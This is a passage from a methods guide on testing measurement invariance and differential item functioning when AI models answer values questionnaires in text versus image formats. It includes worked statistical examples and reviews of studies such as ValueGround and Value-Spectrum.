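Analysts differ in when they test for equal thresholds. *Does Acquiescence Disagree with Measurement Invariance Testing?* (2023) makes thresholds equal first, then loadings, then intercepts. Another common approach fixes the intercepts at zero throughout and makes the loadings equal before the thresholds.

Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023), in *Does strict invariance matter?*, show that scalar invariance permits fewer comparisons with ordered answers than many researchers assume. With three or more categories, scalar invariance is enough to compare latent means, but comparing the averages of the raw answers requires strict invariance, which adds equal error variances. With only two categories, even comparing latent means requires strict invariance. In one example from their simulations, unequal error variances raised the false positive rate to as much as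 19.5%, when it should have been 5%.

Yes-or-no questions, such as those in Yang and colleagues' moral dilemmas, are therefore the most vulnerable. Suppose an AI model's tendency to say yes averages 0.5 above the threshold in both formats. With an error standard deviation of 0.6, it says yes 80% of the time. If pictures make its answers noisier and the standard deviation doubles to 1.2, it says yes 66% of the time. An evaluator could easily mistake this fall for weaker support for the action, although the average tendency is the same.

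### When every item shifts

Tests of scalar invariance compare the items with each other, so they can miss a change that affects all the items equally. In the table below, pictures raise the intercepts of one to four of the helping items by 0.4, while willingness stays the same. The misfit is the sum of the squared differences between each item's rise and the average rise.

| Items raised by 0.4 | Rise in average answer | False rise in willingness | Misfit |
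|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.375 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |

The error in the estimated willingness grows with every item that changes, but the misfit starts to shrink after two items and disappears at four. Similarly, in Chen's simulations, fit did not steadily worsen as the number of non-invariant items rose when those items all differed in the same direction.

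When all four intercepts rise by 0.4, the answers are the same as if every AI model's willingness had risen by 0.5. The first explanation is a uniform format effect and the second is a change in values. Both imply the same means and covariances, so they fit equally well and no invariance test can tell them apart. A larger panel cannot separate them either, and partial invariance, a Bayesian prior or alignment can do so only with an assumption that favours one explanation.

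Items with different loadings reduce the problem. If two of the loadings were 0.8 and two were 0.4, a bias that added 0.4 to every answer would look like a rise in willingness of 0.5 on the first two items and 1.0 on the others. The analyst could detect this disagreement, but not a bias proportional to the loadings, such as 0.4 on the first two items and 0.2 on the others.

Reverse-keyed items also let the analyst separate response bias from willingness, as in the earlier calculation for a single model. Suppose pictures raise the forward-keyed answers by 0.4 and lower the reverse-keyed answers by 0.2. Bias accounts for (0.4 − 0.2)/2 = 0.1 of the increase in forward-keyed answers, and the remaining 0.3 corresponds to a rise in willingness of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375.

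*Does Acquiescence Disagree with Measurement Invariance Testing?* simulated groups of 250 or 1,000 respondents, one of which tended to agree with everything. When the questionnaire had no reverse-keyed items, ignoring this tendency did not affect the invariance tests. With reverse-keyed items, a strong tendency to agree made even the configural model fail, and adding a latent variable for agreement solved the problem. According to the study, the tendency can also distort the difference in latent means when invariance appears to hold.

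The remaining 0.375 could still come from the drawings. If every stranger looks frail, the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed answers may both change as if willingness had risen. The evaluator needs evidence from outside the questionnaire, such as the caption condition or a task in which the AI model can actually help. For example, an AI agent could receive the same request for help as a typed email or as a screenshot of that email. If it helped equally often in both cases, the evaluator would have less reason to think images in general make it more helpful.

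### Male and female personas

Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues (2025), in *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales*, tested four questionnaires for invariance between male and female personas. GPT-4o-mini answered each questionnaire while impersonating about 300 people in the United Kingdom. Before generating the data, the team decided that CFI should fall by no more than 0.010 at each step.

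| Questionnaire | Configural CFI | Metric CFI | Scalar CFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing climate change | 0.827 | about 0.82 | 0.640 |
| Confidence with computers | 0.954 | 0.953 | 0.932 |
| Shame and guilt about using AI | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.994 |
| Anxiety about AI | 0.972 | 0.970 | 0.967 |

On the questionnaire about computers, equal loadings lowered CFI by 0.001 and equal intercepts lowered it by 0.021, twice the limit. Cipriani and colleagues describe this as limited evidence for scalar invariance, but they count their invariance hypothesis as supported and report full invariance across gender in the simulated data in their abstract. By their own rule, the result supports only metric invariance. An evaluator could compare how confidence relates to age among male and female personas, but could not conclude from their scores that one group is more confident.

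The results in the other rows also depend on the rule. The climate questionnaire lacked an acceptable structure from the start, so its later steps mean little. The anxiety questionnaire passes under the 0.010 limit, but its scalar step lowers CFI by 0.003, which would fail under the stricter limit of 0.002. The chi-square test might reject the metric model for the questionnaire about computers. Constraining the loadings to be equal raised χ² by about 37 with 19 degrees of freedom, above the critical value of 30.1, but subtracting the study's adjusted χ² values gives only an approximate test.

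Cipriani and colleagues also compared the personas with real people, and strict invariance failed on all four questionnaires. On the anxiety questionnaire, CFI fell from 0.949 to 0.390 when they constrained the error variances to be equal. Each simulated answer was an average over three versions of the prompt, while each person answered once, so there was little reason to expect equal error variances. Evaluators who compare text with pictures can avoid introducing this difference by averaging the same number of runs in each format.

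### Face-to-face and video interviews

*Measurement Invariance of Survey Data across Face-to-face and Video Interview Modes* (Zavala-Rojas, Keles and Schwarz, 2026) offers a human comparison that is closer to a change of format. In six countries, the European Social Survey let people choose between an in-person and a video interview with the same questions. Three of the questions measured social trust and three measured attitudes towards immigration, all on scales from 0 to 10.

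With only three items per concept, the configural model has as many parameters as the data have variances and covariances, so it fits perfectly whatever the answers are. The researchers therefore had to assume that the structure was the same across groups. The groups also differed greatly in size (in Italy, 2,183 people in person and 457 by video), which makes changes in CFI less sensitive to non-invariance. Instead, they drew 10,000 bootstrap samples (random resamples of the respondents) to estimate a confidence interval for each difference in loadings or intercepts. They concluded that a parameter was invariant if the interval included zero.

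| Concept | Full metric invariance | Full scalar invariance |
|---|---|---|
| Social trust | 6 of 6 countries | 4 of 6 countries |
| Attitudes towards immigration | 3 of 6 countries | 2 of 6 countries |

Metric invariance held in nine of the 12 comparisons and scalar invariance in six. Where only metric invariance held, an analyst could combine the two kinds of interview to study how trust relates to other variables, but not to compare raw averages. These counts may be somewhat high, because a wide interval can include zero even when there is a real difference, and fewer than 250 people chose video in three of the countries.

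The average answers about trust show what scalar invariance and its failure can look like. The table gives the video average minus the face-to-face average in two countries:

| Item | Iceland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Most people can be trusted | +0.18 | −0.21 |
| Most people try to be fair | +0.06 | −0.14 |
| People mostly try to be helpful | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Average of the three | +0.02 | −0.17 |

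In Iceland, the overall averages were almost identical, but the items moved in different directions and scalar invariance failed. An evaluator who looked only at the averages would have thought that the type of interview made no difference. In Norway, all three items fell by similar amounts and scalar invariance held. This result is equally consistent with lower trust among the people who chose video and with video lowering all three answers without any difference in trust.

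Zavala-Rojas and colleagues expected more problems with the immigration questions, because people may feel more pressure to give an acceptable answer on that topic when the interviewer is in the room. The results fit this expectation but do not establish the cause, because people who chose video were also younger and more educated. In Estonia, their average age was 40, compared with 54 for those who met the interviewer in person, and 61% had a university education, compared with 29%. Either difference might change how people understand a question. An evaluator can avoid this problem by giving each AI model both formats, but a uniform shift like the one in Norway would be just as ambiguous.

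## Finding the items that change meaning (differential item functioning)

An invariance test of a whole questionnaire can show that its text and picture versions differ. To repair the questionnaire, an evaluator also needs to know which items differ and how. An item has differential item functioning (DIF) if respondents with the same level of the latent variable answer it differently in the two formats.

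### Raw differences and DIF

Suppose an evaluator asks AI models a yes-or-no question: would they lend a phone to a stranger whose battery is dead? When the request is described in text, 82% say yes, but when it is shown in a picture, only 50% do. If this gap only reflects that the models are less willing to help strangers they can see, the item has no differential item functioning (DIF). It has DIF if models that are equally willing to help say yes less often in the picture version. DIF can also be present when the percentages match, for example if models are more willing to help strangers they can see but the drawing makes this particular request less appealing.

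Briggs, in *Differential Item Functioning*, analyses a 31-item mathematics test taken by 755 female and 745 male students. On one item, 54.6% of the males and 47.0% of the females answered correctly, but the gap between males and females with similar total scores was small and not significant. On another, the females led by only 3.1 percentage points overall, but their lead over males with similar total scores was large enough to count as moderate DIF.

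*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* reports raw differences of this kind between languages. For each item, the researchers subtracted an AI model's English answer from its Chinese answer in the run with the same number, then averaged over up to 45 pairs (nine AI models with five runs each). Loyalty and authority scores tended to be higher in Chinese, and fairness scores lower. But the researchers did not match the AI models on the underlying trait, so a higher answer about loyalty could mean that the models value loyalty more in Chinese or that the Chinese sentence is easier to agree with. They therefore state that their contrasts are not conventional DIF.

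### Two ways an item can change

Item response theory (IRT) describes how the probability of an answer depends on the respondent and the item. Its two-parameter logistic model suits yes-or-no questions:

probability of yes = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ (theta) is the respondent's level of the latent variable, which earlier formulas called η, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The difficulty parameter b is the level of θ at which yes and no are equally likely. The discrimination parameter a determines how steeply the probability of a yes rises with θ. In a mathematics test, a high b means the question is hard. For the phone item, it means only very willing respondents are likely to say yes.

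Suppose the phone item has a = 1.5 and b = 0 in text. The table shows what happens if pictures change one parameter at a time.

| Willingness θ | Text (a = 1.5, b = 0) | Pictures, b rises to 0.5 | Pictures, a falls to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

When *b* rises, every respondent becomes less likely to say yes. This is uniform DIF, and it could happen if the drawing shows a stranger who looks untrustworthy. When *a* falls, willing respondents say yes less often and unwilling respondents say yes more often. This is non-uniform DIF, and it could happen if a cluttered drawing makes the answer depend less on willingness.

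Since a(θ − b) equals aθ − ab, the discrimination a corresponds to the loading and −ab to the intercept. Uniform DIF is therefore a failure of scalar invariance in a single item, and non-uniform DIF is a failure of metric invariance.

### The Mantel–Haenszel test

The Mantel–Haenszel test compares respondents with similar scores on the questionnaire. For example, 150 respondents might see the phone item in text and another 150 in pictures. The analyst would sort all 300 into three bands by their scores on the other items, which both groups answered.

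| Score on the other items | Yes in text | Yes in pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Middle | 25 of 50 | 16 of 50 |
| High | 41 of 50 | 34 of 50 |

The calculation then has three steps:

1. In each band, multiply the number of yes answers in text by the number of no answers in pictures, and divide by the number of respondents in the band. The low band gives 9 × 45/100 = 4.05.
2. Do the same with no answers in text and yes answers in pictures. The low band gives 41 × 5/100 = 2.05.
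3. Add up each set of results and divide the first total by the second: 19.11/9.11 = 2.10.

Among respondents with similar scores, the odds of a yes are about twice as high in text. To test whether chance could explain this, the analyst compares the 75 yes answers in text with the 65 expected if format made no difference within each band. The test statistic is 6.5, above the critical value of 3.84. With 60 respondents and the same proportions, it would be about 0.8, so an analysis of a typical panel of AI models could easily miss DIF of this size.

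Even trivial DIF becomes statistically significant in large samples, as with the chi-square difference test, so analysts also report an effect size. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, multiplies the natural logarithm of the odds ratio by −2.35. As Briggs explains, ETS treats an absolute value below 1 as negligible, between 1 and 1.5 as moderate, and above 1.5 as large. Here the result is −2.35 × 0.74 = −1.74, so the DIF is large. But Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that the ETS rule for large DIF often has a low detection rate even in big samples, so an item that the rule does not flag may still have changed.

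The test has little power against non-uniform DIF. When a falls to 0.5, the odds of a yes are 2.7 times as high in text as in pictures at θ = 1, and the reverse is true at θ = −1. If the panel contains equal numbers of willing and unwilling AI models, the two effects cancel and the overall odds ratio is close to 1.

### Logistic regression and likelihood-ratio tests

Logistic regression can detect both kinds of DIF. It uses the score itself instead of bands:

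log-odds of yes = β₀ + β₁ × score + β₂ × picture + β₃ × score × picture

"Picture" is 1 for the picture format and 0 for text. The analyst first fits the equation with only the score, then adds the β₂ term to test for uniform DIF and the β₃ term to test for non-uniform DIF. If the score measured θ perfectly, the rise in b would give β₂ = −0.75 and β₃ = 0, while the fall in a would give β₂ = 0 and β₃ = −1.

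On the mathematics item with the largest DIF in Briggs's data, adding the group term improved the fit statistic by 18.5, far more than the 3.84 needed for statistical significance. Adding the interaction improved it by only 0.002, so the DIF was uniform. For answers on a 1-to-5 scale, the analyst can use an ordinal version of the same regression.

The matching score is a source of error if other items have DIF. The lordif algorithm, which Briggs describes, tries to correct this by repeating the analysis. It estimates θ from all the items, flags those with DIF and gives the flagged items separate parameters in each group. It then estimates θ again and repeats these steps until it flags the same items twice in a row. According to Zwick, refining the matching score in this way helps when most DIF favors one group, but it can reduce detection when DIF is balanced between groups. She recommends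 refinement when the likely pattern is unknown.

A likelihood-ratio test can check for DIF within the IRT model. The analyst fits the model twice, first with the same a and b for the phone item in both formats, then with separate values. If the log-likelihood rises from −1,204.0 to −1,199.5, the test statistic is 2 × 4.5 = 9.0. The second fit has two extra parameters, so the critical value is 5.99. The statistic exceeds this, so the item has significant DIF.

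Both fits need other items to put the two formats on one scale. *Measuring visual ability in linguistically diverse populations*, which compared English and Spanish speakers, used all the other items this way. This approach is convenient, but it can flag items by mistake.

### Choosing anchor items

Anchor items are items the analyst assumes work the same way in both formats. They are necessary because, as Briggs explains, analysts who estimate difficulties separately for two groups usually set the average θ to zero in each, so any real difference between the groups appears as a change in the difficulties.

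Suppose separate estimates for the four helping items show that difficulty is 0.1 higher in pictures for items 1, 2 and 3, and 0.9 higher for item 4. The apparent DIF depends on the anchors:

| Anchor | Items 1, 2 and 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Items 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | +0.8 |
| All four items | −0.2 each | +0.6 |
| Item 4 | −0.8 each | 0 |

*Anchor Point Selection* (Strobl, Kopf and colleagues, 2021) explains that using all the items as anchors assumes that DIF in opposite directions cancels out. Here it doesn't, so three unchanged items appear to have become easier to endorse. Other methods assume that most items are free of DIF. An analyst cannot confirm either assumption from real answers. *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items* warns that even one anchor with DIF can make the results misleading.

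Strobl and colleagues propose choosing the alignment with the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. The index is high when a few items have nearly all the DIF. In the example, it is 0.75 for the first row of the table and 0.25 for the other two, so the method treats items 1, 2 and 3 as unchanged. The method uses the same idea as the alignment method for loadings and intercepts, but plotting the index across all possible alignments can reveal more. If half the drawings show frail strangers and half don't, the plot may have two peaks, one for each group of items. The evaluator would then know that there are two groups, but not which one kept its meaning.

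Lee, Kim and Choi (2025) offer another automated procedure in *Anchor Detection Strategy in Moderated Non-Linear Factor Analysis for Differential Item Functioning*, which screens out likely DIF items before selecting anchors. With a small panel of AI models, however, evidence about item content is probably a better guide than any automated choice. An evaluator could include some items whose image version is only a screenshot of the typed words, since their content is the same in both formats. These items are still imperfect anchors because AI models sometimes answer screenshots differently, as van Sprang and colleagues showed. If responses to all the screenshots shift by the same amount, using them as anchors removes that shift and leaves the additional effect of the drawn scenes.

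A similar problem arose when school tests moved from paper to computer. The OECD's *PISA 2015 Field Trial Mode Effect Analysis* describes checks on whether paper and computer scores on the international PISA test were comparable. *Reanalysis of the German PISA Data* found that tasks were harder on computer by 0.23 standard deviations in science, 0.14 in mathematics and 0.13 in reading, although the reading difference was not significant. The differences also varied considerably between items, especially in reading, so a single correction to the average would have left many items easier or harder on computer than on paper.

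Another option is to use the respondents as the link. Atalay Kabasakal and Gündüz (2026), in *Paper- vs. computer-based assessment in high-stakes testing*, compared paper and computer forms of a Turkish foreign-language exam using people who had taken both. This assumes that a person's ability is the same in both modes, which is plausible for a language exam. For AI values, it would assume that a model's willingness is the same in text and images, which is what the evaluator wants to find out.

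### Correcting for many tests

If an evaluator tests 40 items at the 5% significance level and none has DIF, about two will be flagged by chance. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* notes that when a test flags only about 5% of items, a sizeable share of the flags could be false.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With eight items, an item is flagged only if its p-value is below 0.05/8 = 0.00625. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected proportion of false flags instead of the chance of any false flag. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its rank times 0.00625.

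Suppose the eight p-values are 0.001, 0.008, 0.015, 0.021, 0.04, 0.30, 0.55 and 0.80. Without correction, five items are significant. Bonferroni keeps only the first. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps four, because the fourth p-value is below its limit of 0.025 but the fifth is above its limit of 0.031. Benjamini–Hochberg suits an evaluator who will inspect every flagged drawing, since a false flag wastes only a little time.

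### When the same AI models answer in both formats

The Mantel–Haenszel example used different respondents for text and pictures. Suppose instead that the same 40 AI models answer the phone item once in each format:

| | No in pictures | Yes in pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Yes in text | 10 | 14 |
| No in text | 14 | 2 |

Of the AI models, 24 answered yes in text and 16 in pictures. If the 80 answers came from separate respondents, the test statistic would be 3.2, which is not significant. But the same models answered in both formats, so McNemar's test uses only the 12 that switched and gives (10 − 2)²/12 = 5.3, which is significant.

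This conditional test works because each AI model's own tendency to say yes cancels out. Let u be an AI model's log-odds of saying yes in text and u + β its log-odds in pictures. Among AI models that say yes in exactly one format, the odds that the yes came in pictures are e^(u+β)/e^u = e^β. This holds whether u comes from willingness, concern about privacy or a habit of saying yes. In the example, the estimate of e^β is 2/10 = 0.2.

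β alone doesn't measure DIF, because it also includes any change in willingness. The evaluator has to compare it with the change on the anchor items. If AI models also switch from yes to no five times as often as from no to yes on the anchors, the phone item has changed no more than the anchors have.

The alternative is to add a random effect for each AI model to the logistic regression. This effect represents the AI model's tendency to answer the item one way, and the analysis assumes that these tendencies are normally distributed. The regression uses every answer, including those from AI models that give the same answer in both formats, and it can handle repeated runs without treating 30 runs as 30 AI models. The conditional test does not assume a distribution for these tendencies, but it discards AI models that give the same answer in both formats. The profiling study used McNemar-type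 tests on refusals, but its 45 pairs per item were not independent because they came from only nine AI models.

A second random effect can allow the format effect to vary between AI models. This matters because an average format effect of zero can hide large effects on individual models. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect such variation. It analysed 1,348 language models on 5,761 reasoning questions and found that items on which similar models succeeded often shared the same correct answer, such as "Yes" or "A". In a separate experiment with 18 models, this grouping was stronger when the evaluator scored answer labels than when it scored the text of the options. Two models in the main data had total scores only 14 questions apart, but removing the estimated effect of these answer categories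 moved them hundreds of ranks in opposite directions.

### Languages and developers

The following two studies applied DIF tests with AI models as respondents, but they compared languages and developers rather than text and images.

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave two translated tests to open-weight AI models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. They tested 102 models on 250 arithmetic problems in 11 languages and 103 models on 400 general-knowledge questions in seven languages.

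Difficulty was fairly consistent across languages, but discrimination was not. In the two-parameter model of the arithmetic test, the rank correlation between two languages averaged 0.479 for difficulty and 0.103 for discrimination. Noise explains only a little of this gap. When Dhar and colleagues split the AI models into random halves and estimated discrimination in the same language for each half, the estimates correlated at 0.614 on average. Correcting 0.103 for that much noise would raise it only to about 0.14.

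To test for DIF, Dhar and colleagues used the quarter of items with the most stable difficulty ranks as anchors, then compared every other language with English. After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, 48.3% of the tested arithmetic items and 31.8% of the knowledge items had significant DIF. Rates were highest for languages such as Swahili, at 63% and 69%. On the knowledge test, questions about science, technology and mathematics had the highest DIF rate, 45.1%, even though science questions kept their difficulty ranks better than questions in other subjects did. Stable difficulty ranks therefore don't rule out DIF in individual items.

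These percentages leave out the anchors, which the researchers had chosen for their stability. If none of the 63 anchors in the arithmetic test has DIF, the rate for the whole test is 48.3% × 187/250 = 36%. The researchers also fitted each language separately, although the same AI models answered in all of them. Ignoring the pairing can hide real DIF, while treating related AI models as independent can create false flags, so the net error is hard to predict. Discrimination was too unstable to provide anchors, so the researchers tested only difficulty for DIF and could not show how many items had non-uniform DIF.

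In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to values, using results from 81 AI models on 398 items from HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful behaviour. They compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models that had similar estimated tendencies to refuse. To correct for multiple tests, they simulated 5,000 datasets without DIF and recorded the largest statistic in each. They flagged an item only if its statistic exceeded 95% of these maximums.

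With AI models matched on one overall score, the Mantel–Haenszel test flagged 13 items and logistic regression flagged 17. Matching them on three narrower scores (for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario and requests to reproduce copyrighted text) left only one Mantel–Haenszel flag and two logistic regression flags.

Matching on a broad score can produce false flags if the score combines attributes that don't change together. Suppose pictures make AI models more willing to help strangers but leave their respect for rules unchanged. If the evaluator matches models on a total over both kinds of item, those tested with pictures will tend to be more helpful and less respectful of rules than those with the same total on text. Every helping item will then seem easier to endorse in pictures and every rule item harder, although no item has changed meaning. Matching on separate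 scores for helping and respect for rules would remove these false flags.

Stewart and colleagues caution that the drop in flags does not prove this explanation. The narrower scores come from the same items as the tests, so they can hide real differences between developers. The groups are also small, and AI models from one developer are not independent. A strict cut-off with 32 AI models probably detects only very large DIF, which may partly explain why the rate is much lower than in the language study.

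In the same audit, closed AI models passed 77.6% of items on average and open ones passed 50.7%, but no item showed detectable DIF after models were matched on overall score.

### Format effects in multimodal item response theory

DIF tests compare responses across formats. *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory* (Uebayashi, Masui and colleagues, 2026) instead includes format in the item response theory (IRT) model itself. The researchers gave 24 vision-language models questions from three benchmarks in four versions: text and image, text only, image only, and neither. In the last version, an AI model could only guess from the instructions or the answer options.

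The simpler of their two statistical models divides an AI model's ability into four parts, and each part counts only when its format is present:

ability = base + image part (if there is an image) + text part (if there is text) + combined part (if there are both)

An item's difficulty has the same four parts, except that the image, text and combined parts are subtracted from the base because they represent hints. The probability of a correct answer is again σ(a(θ − b)), where the discrimination a also depends on the format. A high combined part is meant to show that solving the item requires both the image and the text.

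This design can describe how much an image helps, but it cannot by itself divide the help between the AI model and the item. The formula subtracts difficulty from ability, so the image part of the ability and the image part of the item are simply added together. Suppose a = 1 and adding an image changes the log-odds of a correct answer as follows:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI model A | +1.0 | +0.6 |
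| AI model B | +0.7 | +0.3 |

The image parts could be 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B, with 0.4 for item 1 and 0 for item 2. They could equally be 0.3 for A and 0 for B, with 0.7 for item 1 and 0.3 for item 2. In both solutions, A gains 0.3 more than B, and item 1's image adds 0.4 more than item 2's. Only the average level is undetermined, which is the uniform-shift problem again.

Uebayashi and colleagues require every part to lie between zero and an upper limit. This rules out some solutions but doesn't justify choosing any particular one of the rest, and many of their estimates lie at one of these limits. On SEED-Bench, for example, 17 of the 21 reported estimates of combined ability are either 0 or 2.0, apparently the two limits. In such cases, the result depends partly on where the researchers set the limit.

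An evaluator can set the level by choosing some items as anchors and fixing their image part in advance. If the image parts of the screenshot items are assumed to average zero, any general change on those items is attributed to the AI models. The estimates for the drawn scenes then show how much more or less each drawing changes the answer than the screenshots do. This split between image and model effects is only as credible as the claim that the screenshot and text versions of an item are the same question.

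### When there is no correct answer

Uebayashi and colleagues built their method for correct and incorrect answers, so applying it to values means reinterpreting each part. The evaluator first has to choose which answer indicates more of the construct, and reverse-keyed items have to be scored in the opposite direction. Ability then means willingness to endorse items, and difficulty means reluctance to endorse a particular item.

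The requirement that image and text parts cannot be negative also doesn't make sense for values. It assumes that more information never makes a correct answer less likely, which is reasonable for a well-made knowledge question. But a drawing of a crying child may make an AI model more likely to help, while a drawing of an aggressive stranger may make it less likely. A version for values would need to allow negative parts, and would therefore lose even the limited help that the lower bound gave.

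Having a correct answer also provides a check from outside the IRT model. If AI models solve a geometry problem in text but fail it as a diagram, the diagram clearly led to a worse answer. If they offer to lend a phone when a scenario is written but decline when it is drawn, no answer key shows which response is closer to their values. Human judgement may not fill this gap, because people may be poor judges of which drawings an AI model can interpret without a caption. Uebayashi and colleagues asked nine crowd workers to answer a sample of the questions with text, images or both. The combined difficulty estimated for AI models correlated only weakly with how much people benefited from having both formats (0.35 on SEED-Bench), and on MathVista the correlation was slightly negative.

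The version with neither text nor image is more useful for measuring values than knowledge. It estimates how often an AI model guesses correctly on a knowledge test, but on a values questionnaire it shows which answer the model tends to give when there is no question. If the model answers "yes" to a blank item 70% of the time, its 82% "yes" rate for lending a phone is weaker evidence of willingness than it appears. The evaluator should run this check with both a missing sentence and a blank image, because the tendency may differ between formats.

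## What survey and value-preference studies have found

Researchers who compare text with images change different parts of an evaluation. Some turn the question or its answers into pictures. Others keep the questionnaire in words and use a picture to show the situation or the person the model should imitate. The table illustrates these differences using the question about lending a phone to a stranger.

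| What changes format | Example | What a difference in answers could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Whole item | A drawing of the stranger with a dead phone replaces the sentence | The model's willingness has changed, or the item's meaning has |
| Answer options | Drawings of someone handing over a phone and someone walking past replace "yes" and "no" | The drawings do not mean the same to the model as the words |
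| Context | A photograph of a busy street replaces the words "on a busy street" | The model uses the background information differently |
| Persona | A portrait of a nurse replaces the words "You are a nurse" | The model imitates the person differently |

Only changes to the questions or their answer options test whether text and picture versions of a questionnaire measure the same thing. When only the context or persona changes, the model still reads the same typed questions, so a difference in its responses provides little evidence about how pictured questions would work.

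### Pictured answers

ValueGround, the benchmark built from 224 World Values Survey questions, presents the answer options as either text or pictures. The model chooses which of two answers better matches the typical values of one of 13 countries. The correct answer is the end of the scale closer to that country's survey average, so guessing is right about half the time. Across six models, accuracy averaged 72.8% with written answers and 62.6% with pictured ones.

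The table shows the percentage of the time each model answered accurately, correctly matched the two images to the two written answers, and changed its choice between formats.

| Model | Written answers | Pictured answers | Images matched correctly | Choices that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0 | 70.2 | 90.6 | 22.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 72.2 | 66.6 | 90.2 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 72.7 | 62.3 | 90.2 | 29.7 |
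| Mistral 3.2 24B | 72.8 | 59.9 | 87.1 | 34.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.5 | 59.8 | 83.7 | 35.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.9 | 56.7 | 77.5 | 38.7 |

Wang and colleagues report an average drop of 10.2 points in their main results and 12.0 points in their comparison of countries. The country comparison covers 5,730 of the 5,824 possible cases per model, so missing cases seem unlikely to explain the difference. The safest summary is a drop of 10 to 12 points.

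The picture scores seem to depend on more than knowledge of countries. With written answers, Mistral, Qwen, GPT and Claude all score between 70.9% and 72.8%, but with pictures they range from 56.7% to 66.6%. If both versions measured only cultural knowledge, models this close in text should also be close in pictures. The six models rank in the same order on picture accuracy as on matching images to answers, apart from a tie between Qwen and GPT. Six models are far too few for a factor analysis, but the pattern suggests that the picture items depend on a second latent variable, the ability to interpret images, which would violate configural invariance.

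To control for this, Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison for each model, using only the questions whose images it had matched correctly. Accuracy was then 72.6% with written answers and 64.9% with pictured ones. The remaining gap was 7.7 points overall, ranging from 1.9 for GPT to 11.1 for Mistral. The researchers conclude that models struggle to apply knowledge about a country to an image, even when they can identify which answer the image depicts.

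But some of the correct matches must have been lucky, because there are only two ways to pair two images with two answers, and a guess is right half the time. The average matching rate of 86.5% would result if models understood 73% of the pairs and guessed the rest. About 16% of the correctly matched questions would then be lucky guesses. If the models also guessed on those questions in the main task, their accuracy on the pairs they understood would be about 68%, and the gap would shrink to about 5 points.

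The matching task is also easier because it shows the written answers, which the main task hides. A model might match a picture of a relaxed couple to "disagree" rather than "agree", but fail to work out what the picture stands for without those words. Replacing each image with a written description would help show how much of the gap comes from interpreting images and how much from applying cultural knowledge.

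The average drop also understates how often individual answers changed. Gemma's choice changed in 35.0% of cases, from right to wrong in 22.5% and from wrong to right in 12.5%, for a net loss of only 10 points. How close a country's average lies to the middle of the scale explains little of this, since choices changed in 33.3% of the cases closest to the middle and 30.1% of those furthest from it.

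Some of these changes might have happened even if the format had stayed the same. Wang and colleagues have two sets of images for every question, so counting how often a model's choice differs between the two sets would provide a baseline.

Gemma's reversal on Brazil suggests one way pictures can affect a prediction. When Gemma rejected the written claim that a wife's higher income causes problems, its explanation was that Brazilians increasingly accept women's financial independence. When it chose the picture of the tense couple, its explanation cited their visible discomfort and the continuing influence of traditional gender roles. The picture for "agree" has to show a problem, and showing the problem may make it seem more typical of Brazil. This is only a hypothesis, because a model's explanation may not reflect what caused its choice.

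None of these results shows a change in a model's own values. Gemma was predicting what Brazilians think, and it could make either prediction regardless of its own answer. The drop in accuracy therefore means that the models used their cultural knowledge less well when the answers were pictures. The best models available in late 2026 are stronger than these six and may lose less accuracy.

Pictures can also make questions about culture easier. On *BLEnD-Vis* (2025), a benchmark of cultural knowledge, GPT-4o answered 63.4% of questions correctly as reworded text and 92.0% with images. With images, it correctly answered 96% of the questions it had got right in text and 85% of those it had got wrong. The images probably contained clues that the text did not. Across the models tested, answers in the two formats agreed only 62.5% of the time on average, so a higher score with images does not mean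 that a model answers consistently across formats.

### Images and their captions

An older study, *Value-Spectrum* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), comes closer to changing the whole item. It collected 50,191 screenshots of short videos from TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, and used keywords to find images for each of Schwartz's ten values. It then asked models "Do you like the content of this image?" and scored each value by the percentage of yes answers. In 90.6% of judgements, human annotators agreed that a screenshot reflected its assigned value.

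The comparison of formats used 500 images, 50 for each value. Three models answered the question about the images and wrote descriptions of them. Text versions of the same models then answered from the descriptions alone. The table shows the percentage of yes answers, averaged over the ten values.

| Model | Images | The model's own descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.4 | 91.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.4 | 97.8 |
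| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55.0 | 92.6 |

Gemini and Claude answered yes more often to descriptions than to images for all ten values. Schwartz's theory places power opposite universalism, so a large increase in yes answers for both probably reflects a greater tendency to say yes rather than a change in values. Li and colleagues also coded every reply as yes or no, so any evasive answers about images could have lowered a model's score too. The study has no reverse-keyed question, such as whether the model dislikes the content, to separate liking from a habit of saying yes.

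In invariance terms, this is a uniform shift, so the averages cannot show whether the intercepts or the models' preferences changed. The scores for single values also help little because each is based on only 50 images, which gives a score near 55% a standard error of about 7 points.

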